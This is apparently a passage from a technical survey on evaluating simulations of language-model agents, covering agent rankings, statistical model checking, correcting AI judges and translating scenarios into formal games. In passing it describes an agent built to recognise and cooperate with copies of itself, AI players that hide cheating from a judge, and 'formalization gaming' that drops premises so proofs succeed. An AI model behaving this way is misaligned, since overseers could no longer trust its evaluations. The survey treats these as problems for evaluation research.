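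Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the environment called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These effects are hard to separate because the organisers assigned such labels to whole environments. The labels for coordination, hidden information and social networks, for instance, all appear only in Pub Coordination.

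The paper gives no figure for the drop in scores that several participants reported after the development phase. Overfitting is one possible explanation, but there are two others. Some participants complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their comparisons. The final scenarios also included some uncooperative partners, whereas the partners in the development phase were all inclined to cooperate.

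### Five ways to rank the same agents

The organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, the chess rating system. It gives each agent a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. On the usual scale, the leader's 111-point advantage over the rational agent implies an expected score of about 65% against that agent, and its 26-point advantage over the fifth-place agent implies only about 54%.

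A single number cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Smith and colleagues therefore also applied voting methods, which treat the results as ballots. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs accepts the most decisive head-to-head results first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries finds a mixture of agents that no other agent beats on average, removes those agents and repeats to rank the rest. Its first step is an equilibrium calculation with the head-to-head margins as payoffs.

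| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| CGCal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 |

A fifth, experimental method ranked Fluffyagent first and CGCal 13th. The paper states that CGCal was never among the top five before the final, but its tables rank CGCal fourth by Elo and joint second by Copeland's method. The paper also gives the number of finalists as both five and six. Its tables for the final list five submissions and the rational agent.

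The choice of opponents affected the rankings more than the choice of ranking method. MegaMind, which picks a "personality" to counter each opponent, ranked first or close to first in every ranking in the evaluation. But when the finalists played one another, it came last by Elo, behind the rational agent, and fourth by the three voting methods. CGCal, which looks for common ground while considering its own profit, won the final by all four methods. An agent's rank therefore predicts its performance only against a similar mix of opponents. This is why an empirical game keeps the whole table of results instead of one score per agent.

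The teams themselves also acted strategically. They watched the public leaderboard, copied what seemed to work, and in a few cases disguised their agents' names so that rivals could not guess the design. One team built its agent to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them, which could help in resident mode. The agent finished only 20th by Elo, but a stronger model might use the idea better. Safety researchers would want to know if deployed agents cooperated with their own copies in this way.

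Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to the language model, which lost track of goals or took actions that contradicted its most recent statements. The average of 0.426 describes small-model agents from late 2024 and should not be read as a limit on current ones. A stronger player model would not fix the rankings' other weakness, which is that all the methods start from the same game master's rulings. Their agreement about the winner of the final is therefore no evidence that those rulings were unbiased.

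## What can be verified from recorded runs

A payoff table reduces each run to a score. Safety researchers often want to know instead how often one particular failure happens, such as Ben breaking the quota agreement. A game master has far too many states for a model checker to go through, but researchers can run the simulation many times and count the runs in which the failure occurs.

Statistical model checking formalizes this counting. Researchers state the property in a formal language, check each run against it and report the result with a bound on the sampling error. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, contrast this method with numerical methods that compute the exact probability from the system's equations. The statistical method needs only a simulator that can produce runs, as does empirical game-theoretic analysis.

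### From a property to a verdict on each run

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The sign $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "at some point", and a subscript limits how many seasons they cover. Two properties of the fishery could be

$$\varphi_1 = \Box_{\le 10}\,(x \ge 40), \qquad \varphi_2 = \Box_{\le 8}\,(\text{secret} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 2}\,\text{found}).$$

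A trace satisfies $\varphi_1$ if the stock $x$ is at least 40 tonnes in each of ten seasons. It satisfies $\varphi_2$ if Ana discovers every secret landing made in the first eight seasons within two seasons of it. As *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) explains, such time limits ensure that a finite number of steps is enough to decide whether a trace satisfies the formula. $\varphi_2$ covers only landings in the first eight seasons so that Ana has two full seasons to discover each one if the run ends after ten.

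Each run $i$ then gets a label $Y_i$, which is 1 if the trace satisfies the property and 0 if not. Language-model agents behave randomly, so the claim of interest is usually about a probability. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a logic for such claims, in which $P_{\ge 0.95}[\varphi_1]$ means that a run satisfies $\varphi_1$ with probability at least 95%. Researchers can use the labels to estimate this probability or test whether it meets the threshold. They can also check old traces against new rules, but they need fresh runs to test a rule that those traces suggested.

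The statistics assume that the runs are independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a researcher writes ten backstories for Ben and runs each one 30 times. If the labels of runs with the same backstory have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs contain about as much information as $300/(1 + 29 \times 0.1) \approx 77$ independent ones. Generating a new backstory for every run avoids this.

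### How many runs an error bound takes

Let $p$ be the true probability that a run satisfies the property and $\hat p$ the share of $n$ runs that do. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance at or below $\delta$, the researcher needs the number of runs that the bound for payoff tables gives for a single quantity between 0 and 1:

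$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many.

The formula holds for every value of $p$, so it is cautious. Clopper–Pearson intervals use the observed count and are often narrower. If the quota collapsed in 12 of 30 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 23 to 59%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 15 to 65%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to harmful answers.

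A margin of one percentage point is of little use when the failure is much rarer than that. If $n$ runs contain no violation, the highest violation rate $v$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-v)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $v = 3/n$ (the rule of three). After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The two-sided formula in Nazeri and colleagues' paper gives 1.2%, because only half of the permitted 5% error applies to the upper end of the interval.

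If ten seasons of the fishery take 200 calls to a language model, as assumed earlier, the cost looks like this:

| Result at 95% confidence | Runs | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| No violations seen, rate at most about 1% | 300 | 60,000 |
| Estimate within 5 percentage points | 738 | 147,600 |
| Estimate within 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 3,689,000 |
| No violations seen, rate at most about 0.01% | 30,000 | 6,000,000 |

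Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, timed statistical model checking on Schelling's segregation model with about 320 agents. One agent used a small language model to judge whether its neighbours were similar to it, and the others used the normal rule. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Each run needed 61 language-model calls. At that speed, 18,445 runs would need 1.13 million calls and take 95 days on the same machine, although researchers could spread independent runs over many machines.

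Blando and colleagues needed only twenty runs because they estimated the average share of satisfied agents, which hardly varied between runs. A yes-or-no property varies much more when its probability is near 50%. They found no difference in behaviour between the two versions, but a single agent out of 320 could hardly have shifted the average.

In preliminary tests, two smaller language models sometimes got stuck and never finished an answer. If a game master gets stuck mostly during heated disputes, leaving out unfinished runs would make the simulated village look more peaceful than it is. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs.

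### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A sequential test can save many runs when the question is only whether a rate is acceptable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the quota holds in at least 90% of runs or in at most 80%. The test keeps a score that starts at zero. Each run in which the quota holds changes the score by $\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx -0.12$, and each collapse changes it by $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$. The simulation passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. It therefore passes if the quota holds in all of the first twenty runs and fails if the first five all collapse.

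These limits keep the chance of failing a simulation with a 90% rate to about 5%, and the chance of passing one with an 80% rate to about 10%. For an agent test with the same settings, *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that a fixed-sample test takes 109 trials, while the sequential test takes about 52 on average if the true rate is 90%. If the true rate is between 80% and 90%, the sequential test may take longer and could end in a pass or a fail.

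A researcher can't get the same saving by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping when it looks good. Each recalculation is another chance to stop on a lucky streak, and the ordinary interval doesn't account for these extra chances.

### Rare failures when the probabilities are hidden

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how much a small sample can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

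Importance sampling can find such failures with fewer samples. The researcher draws answers $x_i$ from an altered model $q$ that fails more often, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original model $p_0$:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues matched their brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

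They could do this because they had access to the models' internals and output probabilities. If a hosted model's provider hides $p_0(x_i)$, the researcher can't calculate the weights. A prompt that describes the inspector as corrupt would still produce more bribes to study, but the researcher wouldn't know how much weight to give them. The method still works for random draws in code, such as storms, because the designer knows their probabilities.

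Even with full access, a long simulation is harder to reweight than a single answer because the weights of all the altered calls multiply. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted runs is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight. If that average is 1.1 for a single call, it grows to about 190 million over 200 independent calls, and the estimate would depend on a handful of runs. Altering only three decisive calls, such as the inspector's replies, would keep the average at 1.33.

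Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no altered model and no output probabilities. Applied to the fishery, it would work as follows:

1. Run many copies of the village and pause them after each season.
2. Group the copies by how close they seem to a collapse, for example by their fish stock.
3. Duplicate copies in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones.
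4. Adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total, then continue.

The estimate is unbiased however the researcher forms the groups, but poor groups make it inefficient. In one test, the failure was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Grouping the unfinished stories by how toxic they already were was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. The best version was 2.2 times as efficient, but it used the model's internal activations to form the early groups, and providers of hosted models usually don't expose those either. The fish stock may predict a coming collapse better than the toxicity of an unfinished story predicts how toxic the finished story will be, but this is a guess because Liu and colleagues tested only single responses.

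### Deciding whether Ben broke the agreement

If code tracks the stock, a program can check whether $x \ge 40$. To check whether "Ben broke the agreement", the researcher first has to write down what counts as breaking it, because some cases are unclear. For example, Ben might land 12 tonnes after Ana has told him she doesn't mind, or offer a bribe that the inspector refuses. A person or a language model then has to apply the definition to each trace.

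A grounded variable can often replace the judgement. For example, a check could count the seasons in which Ben lands more than 10 tonnes. This works only if the trace records what he landed and not just what the ledger shows. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of formal checks in security tests depended as much on what the traces recorded as on the language of the rules.

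Where a labeller has to read prose, its mistakes can outnumber the real violations. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $c$ the share of violations that the labeller catches and $f$ the share of clean runs in which it raises a false alarm. The rate it reports is

$$r = c\,v + f\,(1-v).$$

If 1% of runs contain a violation ($v$), and a checker flags 90% of those runs ($c$) and 2% of the others ($f$), it flags about 2.9% of all runs, nearly three times the true rate. That is about 29 of every 1,000 runs, and only 9 of them contain a violation. Checking more runs makes the 2.9% estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

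Solving the equation for $v$ gives the correction:

$$v = \frac{r - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01.$$

Statisticians know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. It needs values for $c$ and $f$, which have to come from runs that people have labelled. When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. With $r$ and $c$ unchanged, the corrected rate would be:

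| Assumed false-alarm rate | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected violation rate | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | −0.1% |

To know the false-alarm rate within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,000 clean runs, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6%. The catch rate is also difficult to measure, because violations are rare. At a true rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 ordinary runs to collect 100 of them. Researchers could instead instruct Ben to cheat, but those violations might be easier to spot than the ones he commits on his own.

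The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in the labelled runs as in the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this assumption. If two AI systems were compared in Ben's role, the one that hides its cheating better would be caught less often when it cheats, and the correction would make it look more honest than it is.

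The correction fails completely if the labeller finds nothing. In one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge flagged no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, so a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

Having people read every flagged run and a random sample of the others takes less work. In the example, reading the 29 flagged runs out of 1,000 removes the false alarms and leaves 9 confirmed violations. Checking for missed violations requires more reading. Even if a sample of 300 unflagged runs contains no violations, by the rule of three up to about 1% of all unflagged runs could still contain them, which is as high as the rate the researcher set out to measure.

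*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models auditing traces against temporal rules become less accurate as the relevant events get further apart and the number of rules grows. So it makes sense to have the language model only label short passages, with statements such as "Ben lands fish in secret here", and have code evaluate the temporal formula. But labelling errors then add up over the run. If each of 40 event statements has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 3.9% of clean runs will contain at least one.

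### Language-model agents checked against formal rules

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) avoids most of the labelling problem by checking tool calls, which software records exactly. One of its example rules requires an agent to follow every search with a citation. Elkoussy and Perez had seven language models carry out fixed procedures with simple arithmetic tools, in 360 runs per model, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

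Average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Every model was worst at keeping the steps in the right overall order, passing 11 to 69% of those checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the order checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had an average score of 0.87 but answered correctly in only 43% of runs. Checking only the outcome would have missed both patterns, just as checking only the final fish stock would miss a bribe that did no lasting damage.

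A run can satisfy a temporal rule simply because the situation the rule covers never arises. One rule in Elkoussy and Perez's study required every name, file path or number in an answer to appear in a tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies this rule because its answer contains nothing to check. When they told the models to use only retrieved evidence, more traces passed, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes came from refusals. In the fishery, every run in which Ben never lands fish in secret satisfies $\varphi_2$, so researchers should also report how many runs contained a secret landing.

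*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the probability that a language model without memory, choosing moves in a coded environment, will reach a given state. A program prompts the language model for a move in each state it can reach and uses the answers to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker then calculates the probability from the chain. Running the language model takes most of the time. The method requires a manageable number of states and a language model without memory, and a free-text game master meets neither condition.

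*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the chain from recorded traces. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each combination follows another. During a new run, the chain gives the probability that the agent will stay safe. In driving tests, *ProbGuard* predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms.

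A similar chain for the fishery might record whether the stock is below 60 tonnes, whether Ben has secretly landed fish and whether Ana suspects him. Researchers could use it to estimate the risk of a collapse without running the remaining seasons. But the game master also reads everything else in its memory, so two villages with the same three facts may have very different futures. Researchers would need to test the chain's predictions on runs they had not used to build it.

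None of these studies checked a simulation run by a language-model game master. Blando and colleagues come closest by checking a society of agents, but code ran their world. Elkoussy and Perez leave coordination between agents out of their rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses formal multi-agent verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The same statistics would work for a Concordia simulation, but the labelling would probably be harder because more of what matters is in prose.

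### What such a bound covers

If 300 independent runs contain no broken agreement and every label is correct, a researcher can be 95% confident that violations occur in at most about 1% of runs of this simulator with the same model version, settings, prompts and players. Changing any of these changes the distribution of runs, so the bound may no longer hold. Nazeri and colleagues observed no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, using the same model and prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An update to a hosted model can also make the bound out of date without anyone noticing.

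Researchers can broaden the claim by choosing the wording, backstory and language model at random for each run. The bound then applies to the average over that mixture, which can hide a combination that fails every time.

An adversary would look for that combination. Suppose one in every 1,000 prompts for Ben makes him break the agreement in every run. If each run uses a random prompt, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs include none of these prompts. The bound of 1% is then correct, since the true average is 0.1%, but an adversary who finds one of these prompts can cause a violation every time. The bound limits the average over the players that the researcher sampled, not the worst case. The proof for the coded fishery did cover the worst case because it held for every sequence of catches that Ben's boat allowed.

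Sampling can put an upper limit on how often known attack strategies succeed. To claim with 95% confidence that none of 50 strategies succeeds in more than 1% of runs, a researcher needs to run each one 299 times, or 14,950 runs in total, and see every attack fail. A strategy with a success rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of failing in all 299 runs. The result does not apply to a fifty-first strategy, and an attacker who can practise against the simulator may well find one.

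The bound doesn't cover real fisheries either, because the calculation uses no observations of them. If Ben keeps to the quota only because the game master's inspector catches almost everyone who cheats, he might cheat in a harbour that inspectors rarely visit.

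## Whether a described scenario can be translated into a formal game

The proof for the coded fishery held for every sequence of catches Ben could choose, but its author had to write the model by hand and left out bribery. In autoformalization, a language model translates a written description of a situation into a formal specification before play starts, and a solver then analyses that specification. The aim is to combine the richness of ordinary language with proof.

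Suppose a researcher writes: "Ana and Ben have agreed on a fishing quota. Each season, each of them decides whether to keep to the quota or cheat, without knowing what the other does. An inspector records the landings." Researchers have tested translations of such descriptions into several kinds of formal object.

### Payoff tables and logic programs

The simplest target is a payoff table. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o translate 110 descriptions of games with two players and two moves into Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of facts and rules. The prompt contained general rules for playing any game, a description of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a finished Prolog version of it as an example. If Prolog reported an error, the model got the error message and could try again, up to five times.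 With the payoffs from the earlier analysis, the core of the fishery would be:

```
payoff(keep,  keep,  100, 100).
payoff(keep,  cheat,  60, 140).
payoff(cheat, keep,  140,  60).
payoff(cheat, cheat,  40,  40).
```

Prolog accepted 108 of the 110 programs on the first attempt. The researchers then read the programs and judged 88% correct in meaning, after setting aside a few incomplete or ambiguous descriptions. Without the worked example, GPT-4o failed even on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its program let a suspect move twice and treated every state as the end of the game.

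*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), by the same team, adds a test in which each translated game is played for four rounds, so that all four pairs of moves occur. A program then compares the payoffs with the correct ones. If the description gives no numbers, the program checks only their order. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, betraying a cooperative partner must give a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

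| Check passed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, payoffs in numbers | GPT-4o, payoffs in numbers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, payoffs in words | GPT-4o, payoffs in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs in test play | 88% | 90% | 79% | 91% |
| Correct payoffs | 86% | 86% | 67% | 68% |

The worst case was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When the descriptions gave no numbers, only 30 to 34% of the translations were correct. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions named the winner without saying that the other player loses, which would make the descriptions partly responsible for the errors.

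This kind of test play works only if someone already knows the correct payoffs, or at least which textbook game the story represents. A researcher studying a new scenario among AI agents may know neither.

### Game trees

A payoff table does not show who knows what at which point. An extensive-form game does, because it is a tree of moves in which information sets group the points that a player cannot tell apart. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, translated descriptions into trees for Gambit, a standard program for solving games. The language model first identifies the information sets and then writes the whole tree. Gambit's error messages go back to the model for up to three corrections. For the fishery, the moves would look like this:

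```
g.append_move(g.root, "Ana", ["keep", "cheat"])
g.append_move(g.root.children[0], "Ben", ["keep", "cheat"])
g.append_move(g.root.children[1], "Ben", ["keep", "cheat"])
g.set_infoset(g.root.children[1], g.root.children[0].infoset)
```

The last line puts Ben's two decision points into one information set, so he has to choose without knowing what Ana did. If the language model omits that line, Gambit still accepts the tree, but Ben can now see Ana's choice. He does best by cheating if she keeps the quota (140 instead of 100) and by keeping it if she cheats (60 instead of 40). Ana can work this out, so she cheats and Ben keeps the quota. In the symmetric equilibrium of the game the researcher described, each player keeps the quota one time in three.

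GPT-4o often made this kind of mistake. Deng and colleagues wrote 18 test descriptions, ran each five times and checked the trees by hand. Without the separate step for information sets, GPT-4o produced a correct tree at least once for only 2 of the 11 games with hidden information. With the step, it did so for all 11, but got only 4 right every time. It got all 7 games without hidden information right every time. For the largest game, a three-card version of poker with 25 decision points, it produced a correct tree in two of five runs.

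The method also correctly translated all 112 descriptions from Mensfelt and colleagues' earlier dataset within two attempts. However, the researchers stopped at the first correct tree, which requires someone who can recognise one. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to check their trees.

### Planning languages

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal.

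```
(:action land-ten
  :parameters (?p - fisher)
  :precondition (>= (stock) 10)
  :effect (and (decrease (stock) 10)
               (increase (ledger ?p) 10)))
```

Multi-agent extensions of PDDL assign each action to an agent and can keep some facts private to one agent. Given such a description, a planner could determine whether two colluding fishers can empty the sea. The planner would not show whether they would want to, because that depends on payoffs and on what each expects of the other.

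*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on translating goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The failures came from ambiguous wording and from gaps in what the formal domain could express. The models only had to translate goals, which is easier than writing every action in a domain from scratch.

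*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that runs a planner on the generated specifications to check that they are executable. The action above would pass this check even though it rules out secret landings, like the `land` operation in the hybrid design.

### Executable programs

A language model can also write the game as an ordinary program, which can be much more compact than a tree. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and recordings of five games played at random. The model wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player observes and the rewards. Software turned every recorded step into a test, and failed tests went back to the model until all passed or it had used up its budget of calls. A fishery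 program would include a function like this:

```
def apply_action(state, landed):
    left = max(0, state["stock"] - sum(landed.values()))
    return {"stock": min(100, 1.25 * left), "ledger": landed}
```

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they had invented so that the language model could not already know them. They compared the programs the language model wrote with the real games on 10,000 steps from new matches. The programs for the five games without hidden information were correct. For four of the five games with hidden information, at least 98% of the steps matched. The exception was gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. Its program got only 75 to 79% of the steps right after 500 calls to the language model, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. In nine of the ten games, a search algorithm using the generated program played at least as well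 as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly.

In games with hidden information, the language model also had to write a function that uses what a player has seen to infer what might be hidden. The recordings it was given normally included what had been hidden during play. When this information was removed, the functions' accuracy on new matches fell from 100% to 67% for a bargaining game and from 54% to 10% for gin rummy. A real fishery is more like the setting without this information, since nobody may ever record what Ben and the inspector agreed in private.

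### Fitting a program to data

Lehrach and colleagues' programs start from complete rules, which exist for a board game but not for a fishery. *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the language model propose the rules and uses data to correct them. The model first writes a simulator from a description, choosing its parts and how they affect one another. An algorithm then fits the numbers, such as growth rates, to observations. The model receives a written summary of the remaining errors and revises the structure, and the cycle repeats.

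They tested this on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital with limited beds. They measured error as the distance between the next states a simulator predicted and those that actually occurred. For the hospital, the error was 5.2 with the better of two fitting methods and 101 with the other, compared with 199 for a neural network trained on the data alone. They also used the hospital simulator to choose a policy, which had the correct number of extra beds but a lockdown five days later than the best date.

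All the data in these tests came from hand-built simulators, so a correct structure existed and was simple enough to write down. The tests also concerned outside interventions such as lockdowns, not players who try to outwit one another. Holt and colleagues warn that their uncertainty estimates for the fitted numbers are valid only if the structure is right.

Suppose the generated fishery program subtracts the landings in the ledger and then multiplies what is left by a growth factor $g$. Starting from 100 tonnes, the ledger shows 20 tonnes landed, and Ben secretly lands another 15. A survey before the next season finds 81.25 tonnes. The program assumes that 80 tonnes were left in the water, so the algorithm sets

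$$g = \frac{81.25}{80} \approx 1.016.$$

The program now fits the survey perfectly, but with fish that multiply by 1.6% a season instead of 25%. A researcher relying on it would recommend a smaller quota when the village needs an honest inspector. If Ben does the same again, the next survey finds 57.8 tonnes instead of the 62.2 the program predicts. This mismatch reveals an error, but not whether the cause is bribery, disease or a bad survey.

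### Valid and faithful translations

A translation is valid if the software accepts it and it runs. It is faithful if it has the same moves, payoffs and hidden information as the situation in the text. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a solver can be applied to any generated game that runs, but that strong play also depends on the program representing the described game correctly.

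*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a program can pass every test and still lack the rule that matters most. Its example is a small chess-like game with a tie-break rule that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 versions of the program from a description that omitted the tie-break, and each was tested on about 40 random games. Nine versions scored perfectly, in every case because the tie-break had not decided any of the test games. A search algorithm using these nine versions scored 34.5% against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both sides used the true rules.

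If a rule decides 2.5% of games, a test of 40 random games has a $0.975^{40}$, or about 36%, chance of missing it. Adding examples of the rule in action didn't help in Aguilar Martín's tests. The language models encoded rules that the text stated but never worked out the missing rule from recorded games.

Mistakes about who knows what are even harder to catch this way, because a record of states, moves and next states does not include what each player saw. When the description of a tic-tac-toe variant left out the rule that hides part of the board, the resulting program predicted every tested move correctly but showed players the right view in only 2% of cases.

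The omission in the fishery starts earlier, in the researcher's description, which never mentions Ben's offer. Even if the researcher added the sentence "Villagers sometimes do the inspector favours," a language model could treat it as background and leave it out of the game, which would still run and have an equilibrium.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes translations that invent axioms or drop premises, and uses the term "formalization gaming" for errors that make a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed. The term does not imply intent by the model. For example, a language model that has to prove that a fishery is safe might add the assumption that the inspector is honest, and the proof would then be correct.

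### Why no program can certify fidelity

There is a general argument that no procedure can fully check a translation against an informal source. A program can prove that two formal games are equivalent, but to prove that a game matches a paragraph of English, it would first need a formal version of the paragraph. That version is itself a translation that someone would have to check. At some point a person or a language model has to judge whether a formal expression means what the text means, and that judgment can be wrong. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same practical conclusion for mathematics, where no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty.

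An English description also often fits more than one game. Deng and colleagues point out that a description corresponds to a whole family of games, for example when it ranks the payoffs without giving numbers. In such cases there is no single correct translation.

The argument rules out certainty, but researchers can still find errors and estimate how common they are. A researcher can also define the scenario by the formal game instead of the paragraph. The game then no longer has to match the text, but the researcher still has to show that it resembles the situation of interest.

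Human review is the most dependable check for small games, but Deng and colleagues say that the difficulty of checking larger game trees is an obstacle to progress. Reviewers can make the task easier by working phrase by phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links phrases in mathematical texts to the formal expressions that represent them, and labels each link as faithful or not under a stated interpretation. In the fishery example, a reviewer would link "without knowing what the other does" to the line that defines Ben's information set. The sentence about favours would have no link, so the reviewer would notice that the translation had dropped it.

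Reviewers can also write down consequences that the correct game must have. In mathematics, *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a translation only if it implies each of several auxiliary statements and those statements together imply it. The first condition catches translations that are weaker than the intended claim, even if they are true, and the second catches translations that are stronger. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) notes that tests on numerical cases cannot distinguish a true but unintended statement from the intended one. For example, "the ledger never shows more than 20 tonnes" might be true in every run, but the researcher wanted to know about the fish themselves. People still have to choose the auxiliary statements and could forget to include bribery there too.

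Back-translation needs less human work. A second language model turns the formal game back into English, and a third compares the result with the original text. *KELPS* (2025) observes that the second model can introduce errors. *SemantEq* (2026) reports that Yousefzadeh and Cao found a large disagreement between a language-model judge of this kind and manual review. A summary such as "two fishers decide whether to respect a quota" would fit both the correct game tree and the one in which Ben can see Ana's choice, so the comparison could miss the error.

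Another option is to translate the text several times and keep the version that most attempts agree on. In Deng and colleagues' results for the 11 games with hidden information, 40 of GPT-4o's 55 trees (73%) were correct. If errors were independent, at least three of a game's five trees would be correct about 87% of the time, but this happened in only 7 of the 11 games. In each of the other four, two of the five trees were correct, so the right version could win a vote only if the wrong ones differed from one another. If the description omits the offer, all five translations will probably agree on a game without it.

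Much of this evidence on checking comes from mathematics, where statements are more precise than those in a story about a village, so it is likely to be harder to judge whether a translation is faithful for social scenarios.

### Adding the moves that open-ended runs reveal

A free-text game master is good at what these translations lack, since its players can try things that the researcher did not write down. One could therefore combine the two methods:

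1. Translate the description into a formal game and solve it.
2. Run the same scenario many times with a free-text game master.
3. Search the traces for attempted actions that the formal game cannot represent.
4. Have a person decide which of these are real possibilities, then add them with their effects, payoffs and visibility to others.
5. Solve the larger game and repeat until new runs stop producing moves that change the solution.

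In the fishery, the runs would turn up Ben's offer. Suppose a player who bribes the inspector earns 10 points more than an ordinary cheat, whatever the other player does (these payoffs are invented):

| A player's payoff | Other player keeps the quota | Other player cheats | Other player bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the quota | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Cheats | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| Bribes | 150 | 50 | 50 |

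Nobody now has a reason to cheat without a bribe. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability $p$ of keeping the quota satisfies

$$100p + 60(1-p) = 150p + 50(1-p),$$

so $p$ falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The new move also changes the policy advice. If stricter inspections cut a lone cheat's payoff from 140 to 90, the original game predicts that everyone keeps the quota. In the larger game, the stricter inspections make no difference, because the bribed inspector looks away.

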